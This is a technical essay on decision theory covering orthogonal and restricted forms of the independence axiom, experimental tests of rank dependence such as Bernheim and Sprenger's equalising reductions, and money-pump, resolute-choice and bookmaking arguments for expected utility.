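For acts like these, orthogonal changes can also hedge two options differently. The act z = (−1, 1, 1) is orthogonal to both y = (4, 2, 2) and x = (−1, −2, 1). Adding z to y gives a sure 3, while adding it to x gives (−2, −1, 2), which widens the gap between the best and worst payoffs from 3 to 4. If the states are equally likely, the covariance of two orthogonal acts is minus the product of their means. So if hedging is measured by covariance, an act orthogonal to two others hedges them equally only if those two have the same mean or its own mean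 is zero.

### The choice of units

Orthogonality also depends on units. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if the second entry is measured in a unit half as large, they become (1, 2) and (1, −2), whose inner product is −3. This is a serious problem for policies, because nothing determines how many dollars of defence spending correspond to one percentage point of tax. A voter whose indifference curves are circles in one set of units has elliptical ones in another, and satisfies the axiom only in the first.

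Monetary acts have a common unit, but the standard inner product still gives a dollar the same weight in every state. Weighting the states by their probabilities would also be reasonable.

For monetary acts, the choice does not affect the main conclusion. Let ⟨x, y⟩ be any positive-definite inner product, meaning that ⟨x, x⟩ is positive for every non-zero x. A linear change of coordinates turns it into the standard one, so by the theorem on spherical preferences, every continuous weak order that satisfies the axiom for this inner product has a score

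s(x) = c⟨x, x⟩ + v·x.

If some non-zero change z never makes the chooser worse off, c must be zero. The earlier argument for this relies only on ⟨z, z⟩ being positive, which is true for every inner product. A chooser with monotonic preferences who satisfies the axiom therefore maximises expected money, whichever inner product the axiom uses. Linear preferences satisfy the axiom for every inner product, so a monotonic preference that satisfies it for one inner product also satisfies it for all the others.

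Without such a z, or when payoffs are bounded, the curved preferences that remain depend on the inner product. With the standard inner product, a curved score fits expected utility only if the states are equally likely. If the inner product weights each state by its probability pᵢ, the quadratic term becomes c Σ pᵢxᵢ², which fits expected utility with those probabilities. But stating the axiom then requires knowing the probabilities, whereas the original theorem derives them from the person's choices.

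This reply removes the dependence on units but gives no reason to accept the axiom. If acts can take any non-negative payoffs, a risk-averse person with the square-root score violates the axiom for every inner product.

### Deriving orthogonality from utility

Chambers and Echenique also offer a version that needs no inner product. It starts from a numerical utility or social welfare function U and imposes two conditions:

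- **Status quo independence:** the average of U(w + x) − U(w) and U(w − x) − U(w) is the same for every status quo w.
- **Eventual linearity:** for any x and y, there is some w at which U(w + x + y) − U(w − x − y) equals the sum of U(w + x) − U(w − x) and U(w + y) − U(w − y).

Status quo independence concerns an even chance of moving by x or by −x, and it requires the expected gain in utility to be the same from every starting point. Theorem 4 of their paper says that if U is continuous and U(0) = 0, both conditions hold exactly when

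U(x) = S(x, x) + g(x),

where g is linear and S is symmetric and linear in each argument. Two changes x and z are then **U-orthogonal** if S(x, z) = 0, which implies that U(x + z) = U(x) + U(z).

Eventual linearity turns out to be unnecessary. Let f(x) be the average in status quo independence, so that

U(w + x) + U(w − x) = 2U(w) + 2f(x).

Now add up U at the four points w ± x ± y. Pairing opposite corners gives 4U(w) + 2f(x + y) + 2f(x − y), while pairing the points that differ only in the sign of y gives 4U(w) + 4f(x) + 4f(y). Therefore

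f(x + y) + f(x − y) = 2f(x) + 2f(y),

and a continuous solution of this equation is quadratic. The remainder g = U − f satisfies g(w + x) + g(w − x) = 2g(w), which makes it linear. Eventual linearity then holds at every w.

U-orthogonality can be very different from being at right angles. If U(x) = x₁x₂, for example, the change (1, 0) is U-orthogonal to itself. Because this can happen, finding one change that never hurts no longer guarantees that U is linear. The function x₁ − x₂² satisfies status quo independence, and raising x₁ always helps, but it is not linear. If raising an entry never hurts, whichever entry it is, then S must be zero and U is linear.

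Sikorska describes a similar definition by Ger, in which x and y are orthogonal if

φ(z + x + y) − φ(z + x) − φ(z + y) + φ(z) = 0 for every z.

For φ = U, the left-hand side is 2S(x, y), so the two definitions agree. An economist would say that orthogonal x and y are neither complements nor substitutes. This gives orthogonality a clear meaning, but it can't justify additivity, because x and y count as orthogonal only if their utilities are already additive.

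The other drawback is that the conditions depend on a particular utility scale. The functions x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ rank all options the same way, but only the first satisfies status quo independence. Choices between sure options can't show which scale is right. Choices between lotteries could, but treating the average gain in utility as the value of a gamble assumes expected utility, and hence full independence for lotteries. Chambers and Echenique accept that starting from a utility function is harder to justify than starting from a ranking. Starting from a utility function may be acceptable in social choice if welfare can be measured some other way, but it doesn't help someone who wants to derive expected utility from a weaker axiom.

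### Uncorrelated risks

When the states are equally likely and acts have a mean of zero, orthogonal means uncorrelated, because the inner product of two acts is their covariance times the number of states. If the ranking orders acts by risk, the axiom requires that adding a risk uncorrelated with both x and y not change which of them is riskier.

With at least four states, these acts form a space of three or more dimensions, so the theorem applies. The score is again c‖x‖² + v·x, where ‖x‖² is the variance times the number of states. If the chooser cares only about the distribution of payoffs, swapping the payoffs of two equally likely states must make no difference, so the linear term is absent and the chooser ranks acts by variance.

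Whether the axiom is reasonable here depends on how someone measures risk. Suppose they use the average absolute payoff instead of the variance. Let x = (1, 1, −1, −1) and y = (2, −2, 0, 0), and add z = (0, 0, 1, −1), which is uncorrelated with both.

| Act | Payoffs | Average absolute payoff | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| y | (2, −2, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| x + z | (1, 1, 0, −2) | 1 | 1.5 |
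| y + z | (2, −2, 1, −1) | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The variance rises by 0.5 in both cases. Measured by average absolute payoff, x and y are equally risky, but y + z is riskier than x + z. An insurer who prices risks by variance will find the axiom natural. Sikorska cites a related result by Heijnen and Goovaerts, who showed that the only premium rule that is additive for all uncorrelated risks is the variance principle. This rule charges the expected loss plus a multiple of the variance.

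This reading gives orthogonality a meaning that people already use, but it does not lead to expected utility. Monotonicity can't remove the quadratic term here, because two acts with a mean of zero must be the same act if one pays at least as much as the other in every state. For acts with other means, orthogonal and uncorrelated are different conditions.

### Statistically independent risks

Statistical independence is a less technical and more familiar idea than lack of correlation. Two risks are independent when learning the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) states the corresponding axiom for preferences, which requires the ranking of two risks X and Y to stay the same when any background risk Z, independent of the pair, is added to both.

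The rules that Mu and colleagues study satisfy the numerical version. For bounded payoffs, these rules are the weighted averages of K_a(X) = (1/a) log E[e^(aX)] over values of a. For negative a, K_a(X) is the sure amount that someone with the exponential utility −e^(ax) finds as good as X. With a = −1, an even chance of gaining or losing 1 is worth about −0.43. Mu and colleagues apply the same representation to lotteries over when a prize arrives.

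Most of these rules are not expected utility rules. *On Additive Premium Calculation Principles* proves that a utility function gives premiums that are additive for independent risks only if it is linear or exponential, which corresponds to a single value of a. A rule that mixes several values can violate full independence badly. For example, a rule with half its weight on −∞ and half on ∞ values a lottery at the midpoint between its minimum and maximum payoffs. A sure $5 is then as good as an even chance of $0 or $10. Mixing each half-and-half with a sure $20 gives lotteries worth $12.50 and $10.

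Many rules remain because independence is much rarer than lack of correlation. With five equally likely states, many pairs of varying payoffs are uncorrelated, but none is independent. Independent events covering i and j states would have to overlap in ij/5 states, which is not a whole number when i and j are between 1 and 4.

The axiom is still demanding. *Meyer risk measures* (2025) calls additivity for independent payoffs "a strong and highly restrictive assumption". A sure amount is independent of every payoff, so under the preference version of this assumption, becoming richer can never make someone more willing to take a bet. Orthogonal independence rules out this effect of wealth only when the options being compared have the same total payoff across states, because only then is a sure amount orthogonal to the difference between them.

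For risks with a mean of zero, independence can lead back to variance if riskiness also never falls when a payoff becomes more spread out. Whitmeyer's proof uses a result by Pomatto and colleagues. If X and Y are bounded and X has the smaller variance, there is an independent background risk Z for which Y + Z is more spread out than X + Z. Writing R for riskiness, additivity gives

R(X) + R(Z) ≤ R(Y) + R(Z),

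so R(X) ≤ R(Y). If X and Y had the same variance but R(X) were larger, adding up n independent copies of each would multiply the gap by n. Adding one fixed risk W to the copies of Y would give them the larger variance, so nR(X) could be at most nR(Y) + R(W), which is false for large n. Riskiness therefore depends only on variance.

The background risk Z may be unbounded, so the argument fails if all payoffs are bounded. In that case log E[e^X] is another possible measure of riskiness. Whitmeyer's theorem covers every risk with finite variance, and log E[e^X] is infinite for some of these risks, so the theorem excludes it.

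## Experiments on restricted forms of independence

Many people violate full independence but might still satisfy a restricted form of it. If they do, and that form implies expected utility when combined with dominance and continuity, they must violate dominance or continuity. Economists have closely studied one such form, Mononen's restricted branch cancellation, under which changing a prize that two lotteries share does not change which lottery is better. Economists disagree about whether people satisfy it.

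### Trading one prize against another

In *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) start with a lottery that pays X with probability p, $24 with probability 0.3, and $18 otherwise. They raise the $24 to $29 and find the cut in the $18 that makes the new lottery as good as the old one. They call this cut, k, the equalising reduction.

Both lotteries pay X with the same probability, so restricted branch cancellation implies that k does not depend on X. Changing X is an orthogonal shift, so the experiment also tests part of orthogonal independence for lotteries. Under cumulative prospect theory, however, the weight of the $24 prize depends on its rank. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates and p = 0.4, the weight is about 0.32 when X is $23 and 0.16 when X is $30, so k falls from $3.22 to $1.67.

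The main experiment had 153 subjects at Stanford in 2014. They chose between the original lottery and versions with larger and larger cuts, and the point where they switched determined k. Each subject received the outcome of one randomly selected choice, and average earnings were $26.87. The main analysis leaves out ten subjects who switched back and forth within a list. The table gives the average k in dollars and the k of someone who maximises expected money.

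| p | X = $19, $21 or $23 | X = $30, $32 or $34 | Expected-money maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| 0.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

When X moved from the middle rank to the top, k changed on average by between −3% and +3%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals exclude changes in the weights of more than 7%, whereas under conventional estimates of cumulative prospect theory, k would fall by 22% to 46%. The small averages are not the result of large individual changes cancelling out. With p = 0.6, the change was between about −5% and +12% for the middle half of the subjects.

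It is harder to show that the same people violate full independence. Bernheim and Sprenger also asked them to value different chances of winning $25, and estimated that their probability weighting is strongly non-linear. But this estimate assumes that utility is a power function. If utility can have any shape, expected utility also fits these valuations, as long as a higher chance of $25 is always worth more to them. We only have to set the utility of each valuation equal to the chance of $25 that it matches.

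The equalising reductions are harder to reconcile with expected utility. To fit the averages in the table, a dollar between $9 and $14 would have to be worth more than twice as much as a dollar between $15 and $18, yet a dollar between $24 and $29 would have to be worth about the same as one between $15 and $18. Such a utility function would be strange, so these subjects probably do violate full independence.

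### Splitting a prize

Suppose people satisfy restricted branch cancellation, weak order, monotonicity and prize shift continuity but do not maximise expected utility. Mononen's theorems imply that they violate both weak convergence continuity and first-order stochastic dominance.

Bernheim and Sprenger's data include a test of these two conditions. In 2015, 214 subjects at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego valued lotteries in which one prize was sometimes split into two nearly equal ones. One lottery pays $20 with probability 0.6 and $30 otherwise, and its split version replaces the $20 with equal chances of $19.50 and $20.50. Mononen reports that this split lowered the lottery's average certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is exactly as good as the lottery, by $0.47, with a standard error of $0.11.

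This very probably violates dominance. Raising the $19.50 in the split lottery to $20 produces a lottery that dominates the original. But an extra 50 cents with probability 0.3 adds only 15 cents to the expected payoff. Unless subjects value that improvement at 47 cents or more, they still value the improved lottery less than the original.

The evidence against continuity is weaker. Weak convergence continuity fails only if the loss in value does not disappear as the two new prizes approach $20. Here they were a dollar apart, so a continuous ranking that is very sensitive to small differences could give the same result.

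The original version of prospect theory satisfies restricted branch cancellation but predicts the opposite effect. With the weighting function above, two chances of 0.3 have about a third more total weight than one chance of 0.6, so splitting the prize should make the lottery more attractive. Mononen's axioms for the theory require continuity in prizes only between lotteries with the same probability tree. The lottery's value can therefore jump when a prize splits, but the weighting function determines the direction of the jump. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest adding an aversion to complexity, which could lower the value of a lottery with more prizes.

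Mononen considers the splitting effect indirect evidence for restricted branch cancellation. But it is weak evidence, because someone can violate both dominance and restricted branch cancellation.

### Whether subjects ignored the shared prize

*A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* (Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues, 2020) argues that the main experiment measured shortcuts instead of preferences. Subjects answered 980 questions, most of them about nearly identical lotteries, and each choice could change their earnings by only a few dollars. The shared prize was always in the left-hand column, where it was easy to ignore. Someone who ignored it would give the same k for every X, even if they cared about ranks when considering the whole lottery.

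Bernheim and Sprenger had tried to rule this out with another experiment on 84 subjects. They added $4 to X and subtracted k from the other two prizes, $36 and $18, so the two lotteries had no prize in common. Cumulative prospect theory predicts that k should be lower when X is the middle prize than when it is the highest or lowest. Only 4 of the 72 subjects in the analysis showed this pattern for both sets of probabilities. Abdellaoui and colleagues reply that subjects could still have simplified the choice to "gain $4 or lose k", which also leaves out the ranks.

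Some earlier experiments did find an effect of rank. Weber and Kirsner (1997) asked subjects to price lotteries instead of choosing between them, so subjects could not cancel a prize that two lotteries shared. Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg (2007) used larger amounts of money, visual displays and filler questions. Their subjects' decision weights changed when the ranks changed, but sometimes also when the ranks stayed the same. This second result violates comonotonic independence, which cumulative prospect theory satisfies. The bets in their experiment depended on events with unknown probabilities, so the results may not carry over to lotteries.

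In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, Wakker (2023) repeats the objection about shortcuts. In an online appendix, he argues that real preferences contain too much noise to produce such stable results. The test compares ratios of small amounts, and with ordinary noise these ratios would vary so widely that their average would not stabilize. He concludes that the subjects must have been following a simple rule.

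If so, the rule must have depended on the probabilities, because k fell from about $9 to under $3 as p fell from 0.6 to 0.1. A person who always ignores shared prizes but considers everything else satisfies restricted branch cancellation. Kahneman and Tversky included this kind of cancellation in their original theory, as a step people take before evaluating lotteries. The objection is therefore strongest if people cancel shared prizes only when the layout makes it easy. The axiom would then describe their answers to questions with that kind of layout, but not their preferences in general.

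*Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* (Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger, 2022) repeated the main test online with 697 people in seven conditions. Participants saw pictures of the lotteries and practised by drawing from them 18 times. In six conditions they made nine decisions each, and in five the prizes were 4 or 16 times as large as before. Four conditions used real payments, which went to one participant in five or one in twenty.

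Participants also answered versions of each question in which X was $1 lower in one of the two lotteries, so the lotteries had no prize in common. In the condition closest to the original experiment, they noticed the missing dollar and adjusted k accordingly. But the average k across versions with the lower X in one lottery or the other was not significantly different from the usual k.

The next table compares the average k, in dollars, with the values that Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply for the original prizes. The last column includes all the conditions and, where the middle prize increased by more than $5, rescales k to a $5 increase.

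| Rank of the shared prize (original amount) | Cumulative prospect theory | Condition closest to the original | All seven conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ($3) | 9.40 | 4.25 | 4.47 |
| Middle ($22) | 3.22 | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Highest ($31) | 1.67 | 4.35 | 4.39 |

One condition with real payments was a partial exception. With prizes four times as large and a $20 increase, the rescaled k rose from $3.52 when X was in the middle to $4.07 when it was highest. This change is about two standard errors from zero, and cumulative prospect theory predicts the opposite direction. With so many comparisons, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance.

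The replication makes fatigue, low stakes and the cancelling of identical prizes unlikely explanations for the original result. But it uses the same kind of trade-off, so it cannot show why other kinds of questions give different answers.

### Birnbaum's evidence

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum studied the same condition under the name "restricted branch independence" and found that people violate it. Abdellaoui and colleagues highlight an experiment by Birnbaum and McIntosh (1996), whose lotteries had the same format as Bernheim and Sprenger's. Cumulative prospect theory predicts that a prize's weight rises when its rank changes from middle to best or worst. Birnbaum and McIntosh found that it fell. Several follow-up studies confirmed this, as did Humphrey and Verschoor (2004) with small farmers in East Uganda.

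Both sets of results are evidence against cumulative prospect theory, but only Birnbaum's are evidence against restricted branch cancellation. If changing a shared prize changes the weights of the other prizes, it can also change which lottery is better.

The disagreement is partly about how to measure violations. Earlier studies, including Birnbaum's, mostly used choices between fixed lotteries, whereas Bernheim and Sprenger measured the size of a trade-off. Bernheim and Sprenger argue that counts of violations are hard to interpret because people make more random mistakes when two options are nearly equally good. An axiom that people basically satisfy can therefore seem to fail often if an experiment happens to use close choices. Abdellaoui and colleagues answer that this is unlikely to have happened throughout a large literature. Random mistakes also don't easily explain why independent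 studies keep finding violations in the same direction.

The way an experiment describes its lotteries can matter too. Suppose people choose between these two:

- $100 with probability 0.85 and $50 otherwise
- $100 with probability 0.95 and $7 otherwise

One lottery pays $100 with probability 0.85 and $50 with probability 0.15, and another pays $100 with probability 0.95 and $7 with probability 0.05. The first can also be described as $100 with probability 0.85, $50 with probability 0.10 and $50 with probability 0.05, and the second as $100 with probability 0.85, $100 with probability 0.10 and $7 with probability 0.05. The new descriptions don't change the lotteries, but Birnbaum found that people chose differently between them in hypothetical questions when they were described this way. Bernheim and Sprenger did not find this effect when they paid subjects for their choices.

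Every axiom stated in terms of lotteries assumes that the way the prizes are listed does not matter. If it does, an apparent violation of independence may be a reaction to how the experimenter listed them. Researchers disagree about whether people like or dislike lotteries with more prizes. Abdellaoui and colleagues found two other studies that reported an aversion to complexity and seven that reported the opposite.

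Mononen notes that there is less evidence against restricted branch cancellation than against full independence. That seems right, but the best support for restricted branch cancellation comes from one kind of question, and Birnbaum's results suggest that the axiom does not hold in general.

### Testing Segal's axiom

Segal's axiom requires only that some mixture weight keep two equally good lotteries equally good, so no finite set of choices can refute it by itself. But together with continuity and strict dominance, it implies full independence, and the usual Allais answers therefore refute the three conditions taken together.

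The usual Allais answers do not show which condition failed. Suppose the person with weighted utility from the earlier example, who gives those answers, now breaks every tie in favour of the lottery with the higher chance of $1 million. No two different lotteries are then equally good, so Segal's axiom holds trivially. The new ranking is still a weak order, satisfies strict dominance and gives the usual Allais answers. It violates only continuity, which no finite set of choices can refute by itself either.

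Segal concludes that experiments like Allais's may show that individually attractive rules lead to unattractive decisions when combined, and not necessarily that a particular axiom is wrong. He suggests asking why the rules conflict before looking for a fault in one of them.

### Testing for spherical preferences

A finite set of choices can refute spherical preferences, however. If someone strictly prefers x to y, a spherical score must satisfy

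c(‖x‖² − ‖y‖²) + v·(x − y) > 0.

For a weak preference, the inequality is ≥. The unknowns c and v appear linearly, so checking whether any spherical preference fits the data means solving a finite system of linear inequalities.

Proposition 5 of Chambers and Echenique gives an equivalent test. No spherical preference fits the data exactly when we can give each observation a non-negative weight, with a positive weight on at least one strict preference, so that both of these hold:

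- The weighted sum of the preferred options equals the weighted sum of the rejected ones.
- The weighted sums of their squared lengths are also equal.

Such weights rule out a spherical score because multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding the results gives 0 > 0. At least one preference must be strict because complete indifference fits any set of weak preferences.

The Allais choices, A over B and D over C, are a small data set for this test. The acts, with payoffs in millions of dollars, are A = (0, 5, 0), B = (0, 1, 1), C = (1, 5, 0) and D = (1, 1, 1). The table weights both observations equally and omits the common factor of ½.

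| Quantity | A and D (preferred) | B and C (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoff vectors | (1, 6, 1) | (1, 6, 1) |
| Sum of their squared lengths | 28 | 28 |
| Sum of probability vectors | (0.9, 1, 0.1) | (0.9, 1, 0.1) |
| Sum of their squared lengths | 1.820 | 1.606 |

The first two rows show that no spherical ranking of monetary acts fits the Allais answers. People who give these answers when the options are described as acts therefore violate orthogonal independence directly.

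For lotteries, the sums of the probability vectors are equal but the sums of their squared lengths are not. Equal vector sums are enough to refute expected utility, for which c = 0. But a spherical score with a positive c, such as the earlier one with c = 0.04, can still fit.

Risk aversion alone does not explain the violation for acts. With utilities of 0 for nothing, v for $1 million and 1 for $5 million in place of the payoffs, the vectors still have equal sums, and both sums of squared lengths are 1 + 3v². The usual answers therefore fail the test for every value of v. The pair A, B differs from the pair C, D only in a state where the two acts in each pair pay the same, so the usual answers violate the sure-thing principle, which orthogonal independence implies.

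## What the theorems imply for the claim that coherence requires expected utility

Many economists and philosophers hold that a coherent person must maximise expected utility. Independence is the most contested of the axioms they rely on. A theorem that derives it from fewer cases helps their argument to the extent that those cases are easier to defend than the full axiom.

If a restricted form of independence, together with the structural axioms, implies the full axiom, then a defender of the full axiom has to justify only the restricted form. A critic who accepts the structural axioms but rejects full independence must also reject the restricted form in at least one case. The theorem doesn't show which of them is right. Someone who is confident that the usual Allais answers are reasonable can use it to conclude that the restricted form is unreasonable too.

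### Which cases remain to be justified

Principi and colleagues say their theorem shows that the critical cases are those in which the acts are anticomonotonic. A defender of expected utility for acts needs to consider only these cases, but they are the hardest, because the main reason to doubt independence for acts is that one act can hedge another, and anticomonotonic acts hedge each other as much as possible.

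Ellsberg's bets on red, black and yellow are an example, since no two of them pay in the same state. The restricted axiom lets the chooser replace the red bet or the black bet with its sure equivalent when mixing it with the yellow bet. Someone who prefers red to black must therefore still prefer red after each is mixed with yellow, but in the usual answers the preference reverses. People who find those answers reasonable already reject one of the critical cases.

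Restricting the axiom does not help defend expected utility against the Allais choices. In Anscombe and Aumann's framework, a lottery with known probabilities is a constant act, and constant acts are anticomonotonic with each other, so the restricted axiom still includes full independence for equally good lotteries. The theorem has more force against critics whose counterexamples are all comonotonic, because they also need an anticomonotonic counterexample.

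Segal concludes more cautiously from his theorem that individually attractive rules can conflict. He allows that fear of remorse may outweigh Savage's argument for independence without making that argument bad. His axiom requires only one mixture weight that keeps two equally good lotteries equally good, which seems hard to reject.

But someone who values certainty has a reason to reject independence at every weight. The disappointment-averse person with β = 1, for example, finds $3,000 for certain exactly as good as an 80% chance of $4,500. If both options are mixed with a 1% chance of nothing, the gamble is worth about $2,950 to this person and the $3,000 option about $2,941. With a 50% chance of nothing, they are worth $1,125 and $1,000. Even a tiny chance of nothing removes the certainty, so the gamble is better at every weight below 1. The usual argument for independence, that the choice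 matters only if the chooser doesn't get the common component, would rule out this preference. But that argument applies equally at every weight, so a defender gains little by needing independence at only one.

### A sequential argument for independence

Another way to defend independence is to show what happens when people who violate it choose in stages. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) gives a simple example.

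The same disappointment-averse person prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Suppose they face this decision tree:

```
First choice
├─ Pay $10 ──── Draw ─┬─ 25%: 80% chance of $4,000
│                     └─ 75%: nothing
└─ Pay nothing ─ Draw ─┬─ 25%: Second choice ─┬─ $3,000 for certain
                       │                      └─ 80% chance of $4,000
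                       └─ 75%: nothing
```

1. At the second choice, the gamble is worth $2,667, so they would take the $3,000.
2. They foresee this at the first choice. Paying nothing therefore amounts to a 25% chance of $3,000, which is worth $429.
3. Paying amounts to a 20% chance of $4,000, less $10 whatever happens, which is worth $434. So they pay.

If they had paid nothing and then taken the gamble, they would have faced the same lottery and kept the $10. This is a money pump, in which someone pays for what they could have had for free.

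Gustafsson's main version has no payment. It starts at the draw, where the person prefers the plan of gambling ($444) to the plan of taking the $3,000 ($429). If they win the draw, they prefer the $3,000. Whatever they do, they follow a plan despite preferring another available one at some point. The argument assumes that a rational person never does this, and that rational preferences never force anyone to break a requirement of rationality.

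Hammond gave a more general argument in 1988. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo 2026) lists its premises in a summary that the AI model Claude wrote and Hammond approved. The premises are that only consequences matter, that people choose at each point in a decision tree as they would if the tree started there, and that their decision rule covers every finite tree. These premises hold exactly when a person's choices follow a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence and a weak version of the sure-thing principle. Adding continuity gives expected utility. Hammond, as quoted by Levi, called the idea that people value acts by their consequences "almost unquestioned". Critics mostly object to the second premise.

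### Which violations the argument covers

The tree above works only against strict reversals, where someone prefers F to G but prefers the mixture of G with H to the mixture of F with H. It doesn't work against someone who prefers F to G but finds the mixtures equally good.

Gustafsson shows that excluding strict reversals is not enough for expected utility, even with completeness, transitivity and continuity. His example has good, neutral and cancelling outcomes. A lottery's score is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. A sure good outcome is better than a sure neutral one, but when each is mixed half-and-half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures score zero.

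To rule out such ties, Gustafsson adds a dominance principle and assumes that if F is better than G, some slightly worse version of F is also better than G. By dominance, mixing this version with H gives something worse than the mixture of F with H and therefore, because of the tie, worse than the mixture of G with H. Mixing with H then strictly reverses the preference between the slightly worse version of F and G, so the tree applies.

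The Allais choices need a different tree, because the usual answers don't show whether the chooser prefers $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they choose between A and B or between C and D. They would pay a small amount to have A instead of B, and a small amount to have D instead of C. But planning to choose A and D gives the same overall probability of each prize as planning to choose B and C, so the chooser pays for a lottery they could have had for free.

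A defender can restrict these arguments to fewer decision trees. Given continuity, Herstein and Milnor's axiom needs only the weight ½, so trees that start with a fair coin toss are enough. This helps against the objection that Hammond's premise includes trees nobody could face, but not against a critic who rejects the reasoning itself, which is the same for every weight.

Using only anticomonotonic cases makes the argument harder to accept. If a coin toss decides between a bet on black and a bet on yellow, the chance of winning is exactly one third, however the black and yellow balls in the urn are split. Once the coin has landed, the hedge is gone and the chooser holds a single bet with an unknown chance of winning. The argument requires the chooser to rank the remaining bets as if there had been no toss, but someone who values hedging has no reason to do so.

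### Resolute choice

McClennen replied in a 1990 book that a rational person can make a plan and keep to it. In the example, they refuse to pay the $10, plan to gamble, and gamble if they win the draw. They get the lottery they ranked highest at the start, and nobody can exploit them. So people can violate independence without losing money, as long as their later choices take account of their earlier plans.

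Gustafsson answers this in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) by considering what the person prefers at the second choice. If they still prefer the $3,000, all things considered, taking the gamble goes against their preference. If making the plan changed their preference, they have escaped by giving up one of the preferences that violated independence. If they care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, they give weight to a past decision even though the reasons for it no longer apply.

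McClennen can deny that the reasons have lapsed, since the plan was the better lottery when the person adopted it. Someone who doesn't keep to the plan loses about $16 in value before the draw, and someone who does loses $333 at the second choice. Only the first person can lose money to an exploiter, but neither that fact nor the two amounts settle which point of view matters more.

### Risks already borne

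Machina objected in 1989 that sequential arguments require people to ignore risks they have already borne. The person at the second choice got there despite a 75% chance of getting nothing. On Machina's view, they may still treat the two options as parts of the original lottery, which makes the gamble more attractive to them.

He gives a version of Diamond's example, in which a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. After the toss, she wants the winner to have it and doesn't want to toss again, even though the other child can no longer win.

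A defender of independence can answer that the mother cares about fairness, so winning the treat in a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it without one, and she doesn't violate the axiom. But if outcomes can include anything a person cares about, getting $0 after turning down a certain $1 million may also differ from getting $0 when $0 was likely anyway, in which case the Allais answers don't violate independence either. Hammond accepts that regret belongs in the consequences if it ought to affect the decision. The axiom therefore rules out very little unless there are limits on what people can reasonably care about.

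The defender needs a limit that allows fairness but excludes the mere fact of having run a risk. A case without regret makes it easier to judge whether such a limit is plausible. Suppose the money in the Allais choices goes to a charity and the chooser never learns how much it received. Someone who still gives the usual answers can't explain them by disappointment.

*Conditional non-expected utility preferences induced by mixture of lotteries* (2020) makes a stronger claim, that independence can't be a consistent norm even for a single choice. It considers how someone ranks F and G when each is mixed with the same H, and argues that this conditional ranking must violate independence if it respects dominance. But an expected-utility maximiser ranks F and G the same way with or without H, and satisfies both independence and dominance. The conflict must therefore come from other properties the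 argument assumes for the conditional ranking, which a defender of independence can reject.

### Risk-weighted utility

Buchak (2013) defends the Allais answers with a theory of rational choice called risk-weighted expected utility. It uses the rank-dependent formula, which starts with the utility of the worst prize and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². If the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, A scores 0.02 and B 0.0121, while D scores 1 and C 0.9901, so this person gives the usual answers, preferring A to B and D to C.

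With continuous and increasing utility, this ranking satisfies all the axioms of Mononen's first theorem except restricted branch cancellation. The theorem therefore identifies what Buchak has to reject. Suppose each lottery has three equally likely prizes and utility is linear:

| Shared prize | Score with $10 and $30 | Score with $15 and $20 | Preferred pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6.67 | 7.22 | $15 and $20 |
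| $100 | 26.67 | 26.11 | $10 and $30 |

Raising the shared prize from $0 to $100 makes it the best of the three prizes instead of the worst. Of the other two prizes, the lower one's weight rises from 3/9 to 5/9, but the higher one's weight triples, from 1/9 to 3/9, so the $30 counts for more in the comparison. Someone who thinks a prize's weight should depend on its rank therefore has a reason to change their preference, and so to reject both the restricted axiom and the full one.

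Gustafsson's answer uses a weaker dominance principle than the one Buchak accepts. In the coin-toss tree, a person with these Allais preferences pays a small amount either way and ends up with a dominated lottery. They can avoid this by choosing a plan for the whole tree and keeping to it, so the dispute is again about resolute choice.

### Choosing once and choosing many times

An online debate about independence raises the objection that Allais's subjects chose only once and met no exploiter. Gustafsson's premises cover every possible situation, so his argument doesn't depend on whether an exploiter exists. But a critic can ask why preferences must work well in situations that never arise.

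Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, considers someone who faces many gambles, a situation that does arise. He assumes that this person is not risk-loving and values a lottery at close to its mean if its standard deviation is small enough relative to the mean. Suppose each gamble has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, measured in utility. For 10,000 independent gambles together, the mean is 10,000 and the standard deviation is 1,000, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean falls from 10 to 0.1. With enough gambles, the person must accept almost all of them, much as an expected-utility maximiser would.

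Armstrong's argument gives people a reason to follow expected utility for small, repeated risks without assuming the independence axiom. But it has to take the utility function as given, whereas the usual theorems derive one from preferences. It also doesn't cover gambles that all go wrong together, or a single large choice like Allais's.

### Bookmaking

De Finetti's argument concerns the prices at which people are willing to bet. Suppose exactly one of two states will occur, and someone is willing to buy or sell a ticket on either state for 30 cents, where a ticket pays $1 if its state occurs. A bookmaker can buy both tickets from them for 60 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. To avoid such a sure loss, they must set prices that behave like probabilities.

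In Principi and colleagues' version, if an act X is as good as a sure amount x, then X + Z must be as good as x + Z whenever X and Z are anticomonotonic. If the ranking is a monotonic weak order and every act has a sure equivalent, this condition holds exactly when the person maximises expected money for some subjective probabilities. Bookmaking arguments usually also assume that people will accept any positive multiple of a bet they accept, but the theorem doesn't need this.

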